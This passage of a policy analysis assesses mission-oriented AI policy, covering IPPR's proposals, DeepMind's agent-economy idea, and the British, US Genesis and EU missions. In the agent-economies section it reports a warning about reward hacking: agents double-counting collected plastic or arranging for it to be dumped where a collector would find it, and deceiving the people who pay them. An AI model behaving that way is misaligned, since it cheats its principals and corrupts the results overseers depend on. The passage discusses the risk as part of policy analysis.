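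One of their examples breaks the rule that a mission should leave the method open. They suggest requiring a rising share of data centres to use AI to move their electricity demand away from peak hours. The public problem is peak demand, and requiring only that demand be flexible would let operators choose between AI, batteries and a timer.

### How IPPR reached the 85 per cent figure

As their main evidence that the market needs steering, Powell and Jung say that 85 per cent of AI applications aim at general process improvements and only 15 per cent at specific problems in specific sectors. The figures come from *The direction of AI innovation in the UK* (Jung and Desikan, 2025), which classified firms with a British office rather than applications worldwide.

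They started from a public list of British AI organisations and added 63 firms, including IBM and Palantir. An AI search tool collected information about each firm from the web, and a language model summarised its business in a sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4 then classified each firm by whether it solved a narrow problem or a general one, and whether it served one sector or many. A firm that uses AI to detect damp in homes would be among the most specific, while one that offers to improve "business processes with AI analytics" would be among the least. The 15 per cent are specific in both respects, so the 85 per cent includes any firm that meets only one condition, such as a maker of general software for hospitals.

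Jung and Desikan checked the collected information for 50 firms and found it accurate, but they call the results "indicative and experimental, rather than conclusive". The number of firms is given as 3,256 in the summary but 3,150 in the appendix. The database also leaves out ordinary companies that use AI internally, where much of AI's effect will probably occur.

A larger difficulty is that the figure does not measure public benefit. A firm that uses AI to keep gamblers betting would count as specific, while a general tool that shortens hospital waiting lists would not. Jung and Desikan acknowledge that general improvements can add up, as they did when factories gradually reorganised around electric motors. IPPR was less careful in its press release, *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms*, where it said that most of the companies were "not directly contributing towards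 the public good", which the database cannot show.

The findings for individual sectors are better evidence. Only 12 per cent of the health products that Jung and Desikan examined concerned prevention, and only 9 per cent of the transport products aimed to change how people travel, for example through on-demand public transport. Nobody knows the right shares, but these are plausible gaps, since prevention saves health services and patients more money than it earns a software company. These findings support a few targeted missions better than the claim that the whole industry lacks direction.

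### Mission economies for AI agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind have extended the idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade data, computing time and services with one another too fast for people to oversee directly. They think this market is likely to emerge by accident and to be closely connected to the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread. They would prefer people to design the market deliberately, with barriers that limit the damage.

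A "mission economy", a term they connect with Mazzucato's 2018 work, would be a market of this kind with a public goal. People would choose the goal democratically. Designers would then divide it into smaller tasks and reward agents for completing them, perhaps in a special digital currency. An agent that produced a useful result would pass some of the credit to the agents whose work it had used. Software contracts could check results and enforce the terms automatically, and digital credentials would record which agents had been reliable.

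The EU Missions struggled partly because cities, ministries and companies had different powers and interests. AI agents might be easier to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues conjecture that agents may be more predictable and easier to steer than people, but they admit that missions have "yet to bear fruit in many areas". They also cite objections by Kirchherr and co-authors, including that missions rely too much on top-down government. Using agents would not remove that objection, because somebody would still have to choose the goal and write the rewards.

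They also warn of what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended. Advanced agents might even deceive the people who pay them. If a mission to clean the oceans paid agents for each tonne of plastic collected, an agent could record the same tonne twice or arrange for someone to dump plastic where a collector would find it. Designing goals, tasks and rewards carefully would reduce the problem, but officials already struggle with it without AI, as the Commission did when it counted cities' signed plans.

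Automatic payment also requires results that a computer can check. This is realistic for some scientific and engineering problems, but much harder for goals such as better health or less poverty. Mission economies therefore seem most promising for goals that are already well defined, and less suited to the social problems for which Mazzucato wanted missions.

### Many moonshots instead of one

Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that AI could launch "a thousand moonshots" and that nobody had to choose just one. The group included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and John Hennessy, the chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. They had tried to imagine an AI equivalent of Kennedy's call to go to the moon, but found it "a frustrating exercise" because the technology could serve so many purposes.

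They proposed 18 milestones, including an AI assistant for scientists and practical methods for auditing AI systems. Each milestone would have a prize of at least $1 million, and research centres lasting three to five years would support fields with too little work. The government would remove obstacles and ensure safety, but people who had grown rich in the computer industry would provide the money.

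The one prize they describe in full is more precise than most of the EU Missions. It would go to a three-to-six-month training course that raises the annual income of full-time American workers who earn $30,000 or less by at least $15,000. At least half of those who start must finish, and at least half of those who finish must achieve the increase. The course needs at least 100 successful trainees, with tax records or payslips as proof. However, the rules do not require a comparison with similar workers who did not take the course. Some people with low earnings in one year would have earned more the next year anyway, so a course could win without causing all of the gain.

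Cuéllar and colleagues disagree with Mazzucato less than the slogan suggests. She never asked for a single mission, the EU launched five, and her instruments included prizes. The main difference is that Mazzucato wants citizens to help choose the goals and governments to answer for them, while Cuéllar and colleagues would leave much of the choice to experts and donors. Donors can act faster and tolerate failure, but they can also lose interest, and a $1 million prize is too small to pay for training millions of workers.

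The two approaches also lead to different policies on jobs. Powell and Jung would change taxes and subsidies so that companies have less reason to automate. Cuéllar and colleagues would aim AI at fields where lower prices create much more demand. Programmers in the United States became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet their number grew 11-fold. Productivity gains in farming, by contrast, cut agricultural jobs by three quarters between 1940 and 2020. Anyone designing a mission to "protect work" would have to choose between these theories or test both.

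### Would the method work for AI?

AI alone fails the five criteria because it is not a public problem. IPPR proposes breaking broad goals down into specific problems, such as preventing illness, and directing AI towards those. This improves the goals but makes AI less central. Powell and Jung themselves report that a main obstacle to prevention is the lack of community health services, which software cannot replace. A prevention mission that was open to any method, rather than one with money set aside for AI in advance, would fund AI only where it did more good than extra nurses or cheaper healthy food.

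The moon landing is also an awkward model for people who want an alternative to a race, since rivalry with the Soviet Union sustained its funding. Mazzucato's defenders can reasonably reply that she borrows Apollo's organisation, with its clear goal and many competing solutions, which does not depend on having an enemy. In a mission on dementia, one country's success would also help the others. But governments would still need a reason other than rivalry to keep paying. Those that fear falling behind in AI may find it easier to fund "sovereign" chips than better dementia care.

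Missions also do little about the dangers of the most advanced models. Directionism mostly concerns how people use AI, and a government can steer uses without slowing the development of frontier models or making them safer. It might even speed up that development by bringing the developers more customers, since Jung and Desikan found signs that many British firms build on existing models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Powell and Jung accept that nobody can be certain of making the latest models safe, and they treat work on safety as essential but separate. One of their proposals connects the two. If governments required independent experts to audit high-risk AI products, they would create a market for better ways of testing them. That could improve safety, but it would not limit what companies may develop.

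The most obvious mismatch is in funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan more than $100 billion of capital spending in 2026. Their combined total of more than $400 billion exceeds the cost of the whole Apollo programme in 2025 dollars. The EU Missions' €1.8 billion for four years is less than a hundredth of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. Not all of that spending is for AI, and a mission does not have to match it to solve a particular problem. Still, research grants on the scale of the EU Missions are very unlikely to change the direction of the whole industry.

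Apollo-era governments had more influence over technology than governments have over AI today because they were the main customer. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, Apollo and the Minuteman missile programme used over 95 per cent of chips made in 1965. Cuéllar and colleagues judged in late 2024 that investment in AI was roughly comparable to Apollo's, but that private companies were paying for it and employed most of the talent. Public purchasing can still matter in health and education, where the state is often the largest buyer. It has less influence over a general-purpose model that companies and consumers worldwide already want.

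The size of the companies' budgets is a weaker objection to regulation. Britain's zero-emission vehicle mandate makes manufacturers sell a rising share of clean cars, and the manufacturers do most of the investing. Powell and Jung want similar rules for AI and argue that European countries should enforce competition law together, because the market would be too large for companies to leave. They also describe weak political will in Britain, where the government replaced the chair of its competition authority with a former Amazon executive, and the chair of the authority's inquiry into cloud computing resigned over its slow progress.

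Conditionality has a similar limit, because a company that does not need public money can refuse the conditions. Past public investment in the internet or GPS may give taxpayers a moral claim, but it gives governments no contract to enforce. Governments probably have better opportunities to set conditions where companies still need something from the state. Cuéllar and colleagues note that frontier developers need the government's cooperation to solve their energy and land problems. In return for a grid connection or a building permit, a government could ask for computing time for public research, for example, which might achieve more than another small fund.

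## AI missions that governments have set

### Britain's 2018 mission on early diagnosis

In May 2018, three months after Mazzucato published her report, Britain set a mission for AI. Theresa May, then prime minister, challenged the National Health Service (NHS), AI companies and health charities to use data and AI to diagnose chronic diseases earlier. The UK government's *PM to set out ambitious plans to transform outcomes* (2018) gives a target that, by 2033, at least 50,000 more people a year would be diagnosed at an early stage with prostate, ovarian, lung or bowel cancer, and about 22,000 fewer people a year would die of cancer. Software would compare patients' genes, habits and medical records with national data, so doctors could refer people to a specialist before clear symptoms appeared.

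The cancer target belonged to a broader mission to transform the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of chronic disease by 2030. The Finnish foreign ministry's *UK aims to become a global leader in AI technologies* puts the mission's funding at £210 million. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, led the programme with partners including the charity Cancer Research UK. According to UKRI's *Data to early diagnosis and precision medicine*, the programme funded companies and universities until September 2023, ten years before the cancer deadline.

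Mazzucato had some influence on the policy. She wrote in the Industrial Strategy Council's *A challenge led recovery* that the government had cited her institute's research when it put four grand challenges, including AI and data, into its 2017 industrial strategy. In 2018 she and David Willetts, a former science minister, began chairing a commission at University College London on how to run the strategy through missions. The commission's influence on the cancer target, which May announced during the commission's first year, is less clear.

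The mission easily meets Mazzucato's criterion of being bold and socially relevant, since cancer affects most families. It also has numbers and a date, but its measure of deaths is flawed. UKAuthority reported that May promised 22,000 fewer deaths *within five years of diagnosis*, which is a weaker promise than 22,000 fewer deaths a year. Suppose a man will die of lung cancer in 2030 whatever doctors do. If they diagnose him in 2024 instead of 2027, he counts as a five-year survivor, although he lives no longer. A fall in the age-adjusted cancer death rate would have been a better target.

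It is hard to say whether the goal was realistic. The two numbers work out to 44 fewer deaths within five years for every 100 people diagnosed earlier. That is plausible if doctors would otherwise have found most of these cancers at an advanced stage, but much less so if many of the extra diagnoses are of slow-growing prostate tumours. The software also can't save lives unless the NHS has the scanners and specialists to follow up on the patients it flags, and a research programme could not supply those on a national scale.

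The mission did well at bringing different sectors together, because hospitals, companies, universities and charities all had a part. It was less open to different solutions. Many methods could make diagnosis earlier, including better screening or easier access to a family doctor, but the government had already chosen data and AI. A hospital that found a cheaper way to detect bowel cancer without either would have contributed to the target but fallen outside the mission.

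According to NHS England, the share of cancers that doctors find at stage one or two rose slowly, from about 56 per cent before the pandemic to about 59 per cent in 2024. Screening and awareness campaigns could also explain the rise, so it doesn't show that the mission worked. To attribute the rise to AI, researchers would have to compare areas that used the new tools with similar areas that did not.

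Although Boris Johnson belonged to the same party as May, his government replaced the industrial strategy in March 2021 with a *Plan for Growth* based on infrastructure, skills and innovation. It also abolished the independent council that had monitored the strategy and was best placed to report on progress towards the 2033 goal. UKRI continued to fund the research for another two and a half years.

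### Missions in Britain's later AI plans

Missions returned to UK policy under Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister elected in 2024. On 20 November 2025 his government published its *AI for Science Strategy*, which introduced "AI for science missions" and described them as bold and ambitious targets. The first is to speed up research into new drugs and treatments. *UK Government launches 'AI for Science Strategy'* (2025), by the technology industry's trade association techUK, reports that the strategy has up to £137 million of the £2 billion the government plans to invest in AI between 2026 and 2030.

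Faster drug research would benefit patients less directly than meeting the 2018 goal. A new drug helps people only after trials, approval and a decision by the NHS to buy it, and delays at any of these stages could offset the time that AI saves in the laboratory. But researchers can influence the speed of their own work far more directly than the national death rate, so officials may find it easier to tell whether this mission has succeeded.

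Its political future is uncertain. Coe (2026), in *Mission-oriented industrial strategy in the Burnham era*, writes that Starmer loved missions but that his successor, Andy Burnham, has an "ambiguous" position on them. Coe thinks missions were a good idea, but that Starmer's government explained them poorly and did not last long enough to deliver them. Mazzucato is still trying to persuade the government. In September 2026 she, Anna Pick and Anna Hope Emerson proposed that the National Wealth Fund, a public investor that now relies on proposals from companies, help to design investments around shared goals.

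### The US Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to build a computing platform that combines its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models. AI agents on the platform would test hypotheses and automate research. The order sets short deadlines for setting up the platform but no overall target. The department announced a target the same day in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

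The energy secretary is responsible for the platform, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides overall leadership. Darío Gil, an under secretary at the Energy Department, directs the mission. Officials choose the national challenges for researchers to work on, and the order gives citizens no part in the choice. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the list grew from 26 challenges in February 2026 to 33 in July. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the challenges include childhood cancer, the root causes of chronic disease, cheaper electricity and the faster design of nuclear weapon components.

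*Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that administration officials compared the scale of the effort with Apollo and with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Both programmes had a single product that anyone could recognise, but there is no agreed way to recognise a doubling of scientific productivity. The White House also describes the aim as doubling research *output*, which the government could achieve by spending twice as much, with no gain in productivity. A count of papers would be an even worse measure, since AI can write papers quickly whether or not they contain a discovery.

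Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) describes the measures of progress as "myriad". Gil listed the creation of advanced AI models for science as one of them. Such models may be useful, but they are tools for research, as the EU's living labs are tools for restoring soil. Several of the 33 challenges would make better missions than the overall goal. For example, a target for survival from childhood cancer would be easy to understand and fairly easy to check.

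#### Money and results after one year

The order itself provided no money. In December 2025, the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). By July 2026, other agencies had joined and total federal commitments exceeded $5 billion. The Defense Department expects to contribute more than $1.5 billion over two years. The federal total is a small fraction of what Apollo cost.

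Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year. A Senate committee instead proposed up to $467.8 million for work related to Genesis. The department is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December 2026.

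It is also unclear how much of the money is additional. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Critics also say the administration's ambitions are hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). If Genesis makes each scientist more productive but the cuts leave fewer scientists, the country could end up with no more science than before.

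The department has chosen projects quickly, selecting 278 in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 second-phase awards, worth $159 million, and six more first-phase projects. It counts 297 projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The two phases resemble stage-gate funding, although the July projects had little time to pass a milestone because the two announcements were less than three months apart.

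The platform's "first tangible demonstration" was Aires Tide, a test vehicle from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) reports that its laboratories designed the vehicle with AI and supercomputers, 3D-printed it, and dropped it twice from 32,000 feet in May 2026. The agency says the process was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. However, 3D printing may account for much of the saving, and the agency does not identify the older vehicle or process it used for comparison.

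#### Part of the race

Genesis directs some AI work towards goals that would otherwise be neglected in the AI race. Rare childhood cancers, for example, have few patients, so companies have little commercial reason to train models on them, and a public programme with hospital data and supercomputers could fill that gap. But the order's stated purpose is to win the race. Trump begins it by declaring that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and he promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". In IPPR's terms, Genesis is accelerationism, although it includes a list of public uses.

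The role of AI companies supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). By November 2026 industry had committed $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models. The American Institute of Physics reports that Google's share included $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they give thousands of scientists a reason to get used to its products.

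Mazzucato would want the public to receive something in return for its data and laboratories. The order directs the energy secretary to arrange partnerships that "maximize public benefit" and to write policies on who owns and may license the results. It does not require companies to share profits, keep prices low or publish what they learn. The secretary could add such conditions, and companies that want access to the world's largest collection of scientific data might well accept them.

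### AI among the EU's planned moonshots

In July 2025, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe 2028* (2025) proposed moonshots for 2028 to 2034 in 11 fields, including next-generation AI, quantum computing, fusion energy, clean aviation and zero water pollution. A moonshot would take a technology from research to use, with money from Horizon Europe, a new European Competitiveness Fund, national governments and private investors. This wider funding could help with a weakness of the EU Missions, which had to rely mainly on a research budget.

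EU Missions and the European Commission's moonshots differ more in purpose. A Mission starts from a problem such as cancer or poor soil, while the moonshots aim to "position Europe as a global leader in strategic fields", according to the Commission's *What is Horizon Europe?*. A few of the moonshots could serve as missions, and "zero water pollution" even includes a measurable goal. "Next-generation AI" names a technology and is listed without a public problem, target or deadline, so it does not yet qualify as a mission.

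The EU's fusion strategy gives some idea of how a moonshot could develop. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition*, published on 2 December 2026, includes a pilot plant that confines the fuel with magnets and a separate facility that uses lasers. Supporting both methods fits Mazzucato's advice to leave the solution open. The EU would contribute €150 million to a partnership with industry until 2027 and €40 million to promising European projects, but it expects interested member states to build and pay for the two large facilities. An AI moonshot funded the same way would depend on whether national governments wanted to pay for shared European computing, and several would rather have their own.

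The Commission cannot adopt the programme alone. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, decide on it as equals (European Parliament, *Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034*, 2025). In October 2025 members of Parliament raised concerns about the programme's governance and its mix of civil and military research. By the end of that year the Council had reached its third compromise text on the part covering competitiveness and society. The two institutions do not appear to have reached a final agreement by early December 2026, so the list of moonshots could still change.

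### How the three cases compare

| Criterion | Britain's 2018 mission | Genesis Mission | EU's AI moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and socially relevant | Yes | Partly: health and energy, but also weapons and national dominance | Not yet: no public problem named |
| Targeted, measurable and time-bound | Mostly: numbers and a date, but a flawed measure of deaths | A date, but no agreed measure | No |
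| Ambitious but realistic | Ambitious, but research money alone could not deliver it | Ambitious, and impossible to judge without a measure | Too vague to judge |
| Cross-disciplinary, cross-sectoral and cross-actor | Yes | Yes | Probably, given the mix of funders |
| Open to multiple bottom-up solutions | Partly: AI and data prescribed | Partly: many projects, but AI prescribed | Undecided |

Only Britain, in 2018, set a numerical target for an outcome in people's lives. The overall goals of Genesis and the AI moonshot are scientific and technological strength, though some Genesis projects may save lives. The British mission also had by far the least money. The two facts may be connected, because governments seem to find it easier to pay for leadership in a technology than to promise a specific reduction in deaths, which voters can hold them to.

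None of the three has yet lasted through a change of government as a working mission. Britain's research grants continued for a while after ministers dropped the strategy behind them, and Genesis has existed under only one president. Gil told Axios that Genesis needs a law with bipartisan support to last. Apollo had that kind of support. It continued after Kennedy's death and reached the moon under Richard Nixon, his opponent in 1960, after eight years of funding from Congress.
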